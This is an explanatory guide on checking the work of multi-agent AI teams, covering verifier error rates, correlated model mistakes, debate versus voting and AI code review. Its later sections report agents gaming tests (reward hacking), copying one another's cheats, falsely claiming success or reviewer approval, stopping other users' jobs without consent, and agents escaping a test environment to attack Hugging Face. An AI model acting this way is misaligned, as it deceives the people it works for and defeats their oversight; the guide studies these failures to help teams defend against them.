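Suppose a team produces 100 results, of which 30 are wrong, and a verifier rejects 80% of the wrong results and 10% of the right ones. It rejects 24 wrong results and 7 right ones, and accepts 6 wrong results and 63 right ones. Of the 69 results it accepts, 8.7% are wrong.

In general, if a share *w* of the results is wrong, and the verifier catches a share *d* of the wrong ones and rejects a share *f* of the right ones, then the share of accepted results that is wrong is

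w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

Suppose a second verifier with the same rates checks the 69 accepted results. If its mistakes are independent of the first verifier's, it accepts 20% of the 6 wrong results, or 1.2 on average, and 90% of the 63 right ones, or 56.7. Only about 2% of the remaining results are wrong, but the two verifiers together have rejected about 13 right ones. If the second verifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it accepts all 69 results, so the second check costs money without improving them.

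Real pairs of verifiers fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both will accept a wrong result. If the verifiers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the wrong results, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then both miss a share

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from shared blind spots. When each verifier misses 20%, the total overlap is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The table assumes the same correlation for their false alarms, which are rejections of correct results.

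| Checks | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| One verifier | 63 | 6 | 8.7% |
| Two, independent (ρ = 0) | 56.7 | 1.2 | 2.1% |
| Two, partly correlated (ρ = 0.25) | 58.3 | 2.4 | 4.0% |
| Two, same blind spots (ρ = 1) | 63 | 6 | 8.7% |

Independence is a strong assumption, even for verifiers that have nothing in common. Suppose 24 of the wrong results contain obvious mistakes and 6 contain mistakes too subtle for any verifier to catch. Each verifier then catches 80%, as before, but the second catches nothing that the first missed.

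The example also depends on how many results are wrong to begin with. If only 5 in 100 are wrong, the same verifier catches 4 of them and rejects 9.5 right ones, so about 70% of its rejections are false alarms. A good worker needs a verifier that seldom raises false alarms, or most of the work the team redoes will have been right the first time.

If the worker redoes each rejected job until the verifier accepts a result, instead of dropping it, all 100 jobs get done in about 145 attempts, and 8.7% of the final results are still wrong. Lu and colleagues call the improvement over the worker alone the "verifier gain", which here is 91.3% − 70%, or 21.3 percentage points. When they let models try each problem up to ten times, this measure predicted the actual improvement well. In practice the gain will be smaller if the worker keeps failing the same hard cases, since every retry gives the verifier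 another chance to accept a wrong result.

### Models often make the same mistakes

Different models tend to make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not be better at checking one another.

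The same pattern appears in specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent judgment a panel contains. Nine models from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each item, the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes is

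k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

On the main set of 1,000 items, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, adding more similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together.

Some of those "errors" are probably matters of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three sets of questions, but Kohli could identify it only because the answers were known. A panel may still give some protection to a user who doesn't know which judge is best.

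A panel of other models is also better at choosing among a model's answers than the model itself. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 produced several answers to each question. On all seven benchmarks, agreement among models from other families identified the right answer better than DeepSeek's own judgment did.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

Lu and colleagues found that verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or a related model had written it, or if it resembled their own solutions. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own solutions. One likely reason is that they already check as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the solutions from the Qwen3 models, but in 1 to 2% of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

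It also matters whether the work looks like the verifier's own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compares how a model judges the same action when the conversation implies that the model took it and when it doesn't. Models were more lenient when the action appeared to be their own, especially if it was incorrect code or a harmful action on a computer, where leniency does the most damage.

Evidence is mixed on whether models favour work from their own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged how well agents had handled customers' complaints, and each gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other three. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), using results from a different experiment, reports that models share a preference for model-written text in general, with no detectable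 extra preference for their own. If that is right, using a different model as the judge would not remove the bias when a team compares an agent's draft with a person's.

Self-review can also err in the opposite direction. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Different models then reviewed the same solutions, and Gemini revised each one a reviewer rejected.

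| Reviewer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another family | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The model that reviewed its own work caught the most mistakes, but only by rejecting more than half of the answers it reviewed. It rejected 18 right answers, which did little harm only because Gemini ignored most of the criticism. Gemini changed three right answers, each to a wrong one. Catch rate alone is therefore not enough to judge a verifier, and a team whose workers follow every criticism needs a particularly accurate one.

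### A different model, a fresh context or a different method

Tanveer's results favour using a different model as the reviewer, as long as it is good enough. The outside reviewer raised the number of correct answers by 12 and made no correct answer wrong, while the weak reviewer doubled the token use and changed nothing. But the test covered only one worker and 100 problems, and the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. The gap between 58% and 64% could also be due to chance.

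Gorbett and colleagues are less optimistic about using a different model as the checker. They had 15 models with public weights, from five families, judge whether fixed statements were true, and used simple classifiers to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

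The formula shows why the benefit is so small. In the example with 30 wrong results, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the number that both verifiers miss from 2.9 to 2.4. Reducing each verifier's miss rate from 20% to 15% at the original correlation lowers it to about 2.1. So it makes sense to prioritise accuracy over using a different family when choosing a verifier. The share of false statements that both verifiers accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so testing the actual pair is more useful than relying on a rule about families.

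Reviewing work in a fresh context helps less than its popularity suggests. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including Python functions, technical documents and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed each piece several times under four conditions.

| What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors |
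|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| The whole session that produced the work | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| The original request and the finished work, in a fresh session | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| The whole session and an earlier review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the old one. Its advantage over a single self-review disappeared after Song corrected the first version of the study and excluded a set of records that could not be verified. The false-alarm figures probably make the reviewers look worse than they were, because reviewers got no credit for finding genuine mistakes that Song hadn't planted. But reviewers caught less than a third of the planted errors in every condition, so one read-through by an agent is a weak check, even in a fresh session.

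Giving the verifier a different method of checking is the most promising way to make it independent, although these studies don't compare this directly with the other two ways. A test that runs faulty code will fail whether or not the models share a misconception about the code. The study of Colombian law similarly recommends better models or grounding in sources over consensus. But the method has to bring in new evidence. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, fewer shared mistakes got through, but only because the readings were more accurate, as their errors were just as correlated as those in the written answers.

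### Debate against a simple vote

In a debate, agents answer separately, read one another's answers and then revise their own. This lets them correct mistakes, but every round uses tokens that could have gone to more independent answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025) found that voting did better than debate.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made a larger comparison with 23 fairly small models. They had three copies of each model debate for three rounds, producing nine answers, and compared this with a vote among nine answers that the same model gave independently. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

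| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate was clearly better than a single answer, but the only reliable difference between debate and voting was on common sense, where voting did better. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. Nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange.

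Debate did no better than voting even when the agents were different models. Across 80 mixed teams of three, debate averaged 88.4% and a vote among the same models averaged 89.4%. The mixed teams were better at correcting themselves, overturning 64% of wrong first-round majorities compared with 43% for teams of identical models, but voting made equally good use of the same answers. Giving the agents different personalities, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, made the debates worse.

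One explanation treats debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. An agent that reads the others' answers may move towards the right answer or away from it, and if these movements cancel out on average, more rounds cannot raise the expected accuracy. Debate can raise it only if something makes agents move towards the right answer on average, such as evidence that only one agent holds or a claim that the others can test.

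There are exceptions to the general result. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o agents had to infer unstated details about products. With ten calls to the model in each arrangement, debate scored 87.91%, a vote 86.69% and a single answer 85.68%. The debate calls were probably longer, so debate probably used somewhat more computation. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports a slight average advantage for debate over voting, though many of debate's wins were offset by losses. Ferreira and colleagues tested only small models, and stronger ones may argue better. For now, a vote is the sensible default for short answers, and more than one exchange in a debate is rarely worthwhile.

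### What happens when AI reviews code

AI review suits programming because agents now propose far more changes than people can read carefully. A proposed change to a shared program is called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

Many agent-written changes get little human attention. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) summarises research that found no record of a human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. It also describes a separate study that used tools that inspect code without running it, and found that 22.7% of the problems agents had introduced were still in the latest version of the program.

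AI reviewers find faults but also raise many false alarms. In Song's experiment, the review in a fresh session did better on code than on documents or scripts. Across all three kinds of work, though, a typical review listed 4.5 problems, of which only 1.4 were planted errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports "systematic overcorrection" when models judge whether code meets its requirements, meaning they demand changes to correct code. The opinion survey *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites a finding that reviews of agents' pull requests concentrate on style and neglect deeper problems. If a reviewer complains about variable names and misses a security hole, people spend time reading the complaints and still have to deal with the hole later.

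The effect on what gets merged is harder to establish. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 9,799 agent-written pull requests that people had reviewed. Of those merged, 15.4% had needed a reviewer's feedback or direct changes. Pull requests from Codex and Cursor were usually merged with little discussion, whereas those from Copilot and Devin more often involved a reviewer. An agent's merge rate can therefore be high because its work was good, because a person repaired it, or because nobody looked closely.

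Studies disagree about whether agents' pull requests are larger or smaller than people's, although many use the same dataset. To find out what an AI reviewer adds, a company could have it review a random half of its pull requests and compare how many faults users later find in each half. Comments and merges are easier to count, but they are weak evidence of whether the program improved.

### When no test exists

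The hardest results to check are those on which experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. It may take months to show that a proposal is good, so no quick test can settle which one is better.

To provide answers to compare the models with, four experienced researchers scored groups of proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their preferences agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68% among the preferences they held strongly afterwards. Some early disagreements had ordinary causes, such as one person misreading a proposal. Keeping only the pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score left 92 comparisons, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

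The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and most models did about as well as guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. General ability does not seem to be enough, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they are among the best models on general benchmarks for agents.

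A verifier this unreliable helps little. If it judged both right and wrong results correctly 60% of the time in the example of 100 results, it would reject 28 of the 70 right ones, and 22% of the results it accepted would still be wrong.

The test may underestimate the models. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 used very few tokens, which is hardly enough for either to form a considered opinion. Even so, a team with no test for its work should first look for a part it can measure, and leave the rest to a person's judgment.

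### A procedure for checking

1. **Decide what to check.** Before the run, list the ways a result could be wrong and what each would cost. Check everything that other agents will build on or that is hard to undo, and a random sample of the rest.
2. **Check early.** Put a check at each important handoff, so that a mistake in the first stage doesn't reach the last. Let several checks run at once, because Cursor's workers ended up waiting for a single agent that reviewed everything.
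3. **Choose the verifier.** Run tests automatically wherever they exist. For the rest, use an accurate model in a fresh context, preferably from a different family. Give it the requirements, the result and the sources, but not the worker's reasoning or anyone else's verdict.
4. **Demand evidence.** The verifier should give a verdict on each claim, with the passage or test output that supports it, and say what it could not check.
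5. **Settle disagreements.** The worker should be able to answer a rejection with evidence of its own. After two failed attempts, a person should decide, although a person's time is limited. Rejecting a dishonest result does not by itself stop other agents from copying the trick.

For one of the car seats, the verifier's report might look like this:

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The maker recalled the seat in March 2023 because of its buckle | Right | The date and the defect match the regulator's notice |
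| The recall affected 41,000 seats | Wrong | The notice gives 14,000 |
| There were no other recalls after 2020 | Not checked | A search under the seat's older model name returned an error |

A verifier that can only answer "right" or "wrong" would have to guess about the last claim, and the guess would look just like a real check.

Before trusting the verifier, the user should test it with planted errors. They can take 40 results known to be right, introduce errors into 20 of them, and shuffle all 40 together. The errors should resemble those the workers make, and should include omissions. In Song's experiment, reviewers in a fresh session found 48% of factual errors but only 19% of missing information, so an average across error types can hide a serious weakness. If the verifier catches 16 of the 20 altered results, its true catch rate could be from about 58% to 92%. If it catches 80 of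 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. The 20 unchanged results give a rough idea of how often it raises false alarms.

These two rates also help to estimate how many mistakes get through in real work. If the verifier rejects a share *r* of the real results, the share that was wrong to begin with is about

w = (r − f)/(d − f)

In the earlier example, the verifier rejected 31 of 100 results, so w = (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30. It misses 20% of the 30 wrong results, so 6 of the results it accepted are wrong. If the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, as they often are, the number of wrong results it accepted is higher. A person should therefore read some of the accepted results as well.

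Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test of a verifier for cases where nobody knows the right answers. The verifier is given a claim and its opposite in separate sessions, for example "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If it accepts both, it must be wrong about one of them. This catches a verifier that contradicts itself, but not one that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

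## Keeping misconduct from spreading through a team

Tests and verifiers mainly guard against honest mistakes. An agent that cheats is harder to catch, because it shapes its work to pass the check. Cheating, which researchers also call reward hacking, means meeting the letter of a test or instruction while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent that can't repair a program might write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, so that the test passes even though the program is still broken.

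Teams make misconduct worse because agents can see and copy one another's cheating, and an agent that notices a problem can leave it for another agent to deal with.

Cheating also happens in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it could not convert. Others falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work, so a lead agent should look for the approval in the reviewer's own output. Asking an agent whether it cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would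 not admit it.

### From one agent to 256

A cheating rate that seems negligible for one agent matters in a large team. The table shows the chance that at least one agent in a team cheats, if the agents cheat independently. It uses the same formula as the earlier calculation of the chance that at least one of several independent agents solves a problem.

The rates for a single agent come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, and from a report on it, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

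| Model | One agent | Team of 10 | Team of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 87% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% | 94% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 34% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

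These rates are rough estimates. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the chance that at least one agent in a team of ten cheats could be anywhere from 11% to 56%. Rates can also be higher on difficult jobs, as in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

The assumption that agents cheat independently of one another is the weaker one, because agents in a team often run on the same model and face the same temptation. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. If ten agents worked on that one scenario, at least one would cheat 89% of the time.

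Agents on the same model tend to make the same choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents that shared one record completed more jobs when each agent also received a different number. With one model, Sol, the groups averaged 6.00 jobs without numbers, 7.25 with different numbers, and 5.12 when all nine agents received the same number. This is another reason to doubt that ten copies of a model will behave like ten separate people, though the experiment was not about cheating.

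### What agents do after seeing a cheat

Agents also stop being independent when they can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 experiments, each with a design and predictions fixed in advance. Every agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade writing special code for the tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

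Vaid ran 20,111 agents on five OpenAI models and Claude Opus 5.5, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results are much more certain for Luna than for the other models.

When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds, with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated, even though the record was still empty.

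The difference was explained by one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

Among the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The two groups are not perfectly comparable, because some problems may have been easier to cheat on than others. The experiments in which Vaid planted the cheats are a fairer test and show the same pattern.

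| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

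When agents copy one another, a single cheat can turn into many. If ten agents work independently and each cheats 0.8% of the time, they produce an average of 0.08 cheats per job. Suppose instead that the first cheat enters the record before the other nine agents submit, and that 94% of them copy it. A cheat still starts in about 8% of jobs, but each of those jobs now ends up with nine or ten cheats, which raises the average to about 0.73 per job. The agents' agreement also stops being evidence that they are right, as with correlated errors among verifiers.

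### Why rejecting a cheat is not enough

A verifier that catches a cheat keeps it out of the finished work, but other agents may already have read it. Vaid showed agents the same cheat under different labels. The agents copied it far more often when the record marked it as accepted, but most still copied it when the record marked it as rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

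In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is excellent compared with most verifiers. Even so, 59 of the 172 workers that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) also cheated. Some of them might have cheated anyway, because a third of the agents in the first team experiment cheated before seeing any cheat.

Vaid suggests that the copying may happen because agents take an accepted cheat as permission, or because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't. The sentence about acceptance supports the first explanation, because it raised cheating without showing agents any method. The copying of rejected cheats supports the second, since a rejected entry still contains code that works. Both explanations are probably right, so a team needs to control what agents can read as well as what they are told about it.

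### Carry-over, networks and warnings

Agents that see cheating accepted on one job can carry the habit to the next. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%, so starting a fresh session removed most of the effect.

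Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any label. Each network had one planted agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

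Network size does not explain this, because only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when their record was empty. Watching honest colleagues fail explains a small part of it, since 14% of agents in a separate experiment cheated after seeing six honest attempts fail the faulty test. But cheating does not always carry over to new work. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

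How much warnings from honest agents helped depended on where and when they appeared. A chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. A note in the record from an honest agent explaining why it had stopped made almost no difference. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

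A rule from epidemiology roughly predicts when cheating will spread. If *k* agents see a cheat and each copies it with probability *q*, one cheat leads on average to *kq* new ones, so cheating grows when *kq* is above 1. The table applies this rule to Vaid's figures for Luna, with six agents reading each cheat.

| What the readers saw | Share that cheated | New cheats from one |
|---|---|---|
| A cheat marked accepted | 94% | 5.6 |
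| An unlabelled cheat, no warning | 76% | 4.6 |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% | 2.1 |
| An unlabelled cheat and one warning | 15% | 0.9 |
| An unlabelled cheat and two warnings | 2.5% | 0.15 |

The rule overestimates the spread, because some readers would have cheated anyway and neighbours often read the same cheat. It also leaves out later agents who never see the warning. Still, it suggests that having fewer agents read unchecked work can help as much as making each one less likely to copy. At a copying rate of 34%, cheating would die out if no more than two agents read each agent's work.

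### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A team can also do harm without any agent breaking a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

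These goals conflict. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. A budget averaging $1,000 per patient covers treatment for only 14 people, so a program that stays within budget misses at least half of the sepsis cases. Catching 27 of the 28 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal mattered more, and Srinivasan and colleagues used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score.

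Each team had a project manager, which split the program into eight parts, and eight coders, which each wrote one part. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than single agents. The table shows how much each arrangement changed the score of an ordinary team.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
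| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +78.9 | +53.5 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +23.1 | +15.8 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +37.6 | +7.3 | +36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +15.9 | +5.3 | +19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | −0.6 | +10.5 | +10.9 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change anyone's part. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing the work. Only the two together worked reliably. Having agents review one another's code did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were instructed to test the effect on the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close it either.

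Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. To measure it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and judge whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases and, if so, whether any tried to fix the problem. The model also marked agents that passed the problem to a colleague or argued that it didn't need fixing, and it had to support every "yes" with a quotation.

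Across all five models, a single agent's advantage over a team was 24.1 points. Among runs with the same answers to the three questions, it was only 3.9 points, so testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap. The same comparison reduced the safety lead's advantage from 26.4 points to 6.4. The safety document's advantage hardly changed, so the document probably worked by making the coders more cautious within their own parts.

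This is good evidence for the diagnosis but not proof. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but could only observe the three behaviours, which may coincide with other differences between runs. The score also rewards caution, since a program that treats everybody catches every case, at a cost of $4,000 a patient. In a second task, involving a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap. A safety lead alone added 1.5 points there, compared with 8.5 for the lead and the document together.

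More capable models did not reliably have a smaller gap either. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the recommender. A good result from one agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

### When every user has an agent

Responsibility becomes even less clear when the agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. The users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order, when the agents in the team could message one another.

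| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Merge queue | Share of the best possible value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

For group orders and bookings, the shared agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

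The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, which Opus 5 agents never did. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. For most of the patients they missed, at least one agent had all the necessary facts by the end.

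The remedies also differed between tasks. A lead that set priorities improved results in computing-budget teams of every size. With group orders, letting only a lead check out helped no more than rerunning the job. Agents there were placing the order before reading their colleagues' messages. Blocking checkout until the agent had read them fixed 73.1% of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5% for a plain rerun. At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score to 95.3%, well above the shared agent's original score.

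These users had competing wishes, so the results do not apply directly to a team working for one person. But such a team can have the same faults if its agents share a budget or can all submit the final result.

### The models' aims or the group?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fault in such a case could lie in what the models are trying to achieve, which calls for better training, or in how they work as a group, which calls for better-organised teams.

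The case for blaming the models' aims is that agents also cheat when they work alone, at rates from 0.8% to 62.8% in Gray Swan's tests. An agent that puts its score ahead of the job will look for a shortcut however the agents are organised. In Vaid's experiments, Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheat as the other models but did not copy it, so working in a group doesn't make every model cheat.

However, Vaid's Luna agents had the same training whether they worked alone or in a team, and what they saw in the record changed their behaviour a great deal. The sepsis teams are even stronger evidence, because nothing suggests that their agents had bad aims. They did only the parts they had been given, which is usually what a user wants. Training agents to intervene more would not be a simple remedy, because agents that act beyond their assignment can also cause harm, as Srinivasan and colleagues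 point out.

The Hugging Face incident cannot settle the question. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had more than a thousand very long transcripts to investigate and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". It also lacked a small part of the agents' communication. The experiments suggest that the models' aims largely determine how often an agent starts to cheat, while the group affects how far the cheating spreads and whether anyone stops it. Better training would reduce the risk that an agent starts to cheat, but it would not make anyone responsible for the whole job.

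### What to do about it

Telling agents not to cheat is the simplest measure and worth including, but a team can't depend on it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even so, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one version of the instructions.

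Removing the opportunity to cheat seems to work better. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that made the task environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 87.7%, without reducing the share of tasks agents completed. If a test is known to be faulty and can't be repaired immediately, the agents should be told. In Vaid's experiments, telling agents about the fault in a note cut copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna.

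| Measure | How strong the support is |
|---|---|
| Repair faulty tests and close shortcuts before the run | Good, though mostly from benchmark tasks |
| Mark work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see | Good evidence that acceptance spreads cheating, but Vaid did not test hidden tests as a remedy |
| Delete rejected cheats from the shared record | Plausible but untested |
| Send warnings to the team chat before anything is accepted | Strong for Luna on programming problems |
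| Start each new job in a fresh session | Moderate, from two experiments with one model |
| Name a safety lead and write a safety specification | Moderate, from Claude models only, and better together than alone |
| Make agents read their messages before a final action | Moderate, from two Claude models in one setting |
| Choose a model with a low cheating rate | Moderate, because the rates are uncertain and teams behave differently |

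A user can also test the team by planting one accepted cheat in a copy of the shared record, giving agents a task with the weakness it exploited, and counting how many repeat the cheat. If 10 of 20 agents do, the team is not ready to share unchecked work. If none of the 20 do, the true copying rate could still be as high as about 14%, which is reassuring for a team of five but not for a swarm of hundreds.

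## Setting limits and supervising the team

Even a team that never cheats can email the wrong person, overspend or give away private information. The user can prevent much of this by deciding before the run what the agents may do, and by setting aside enough time to review what they have done.

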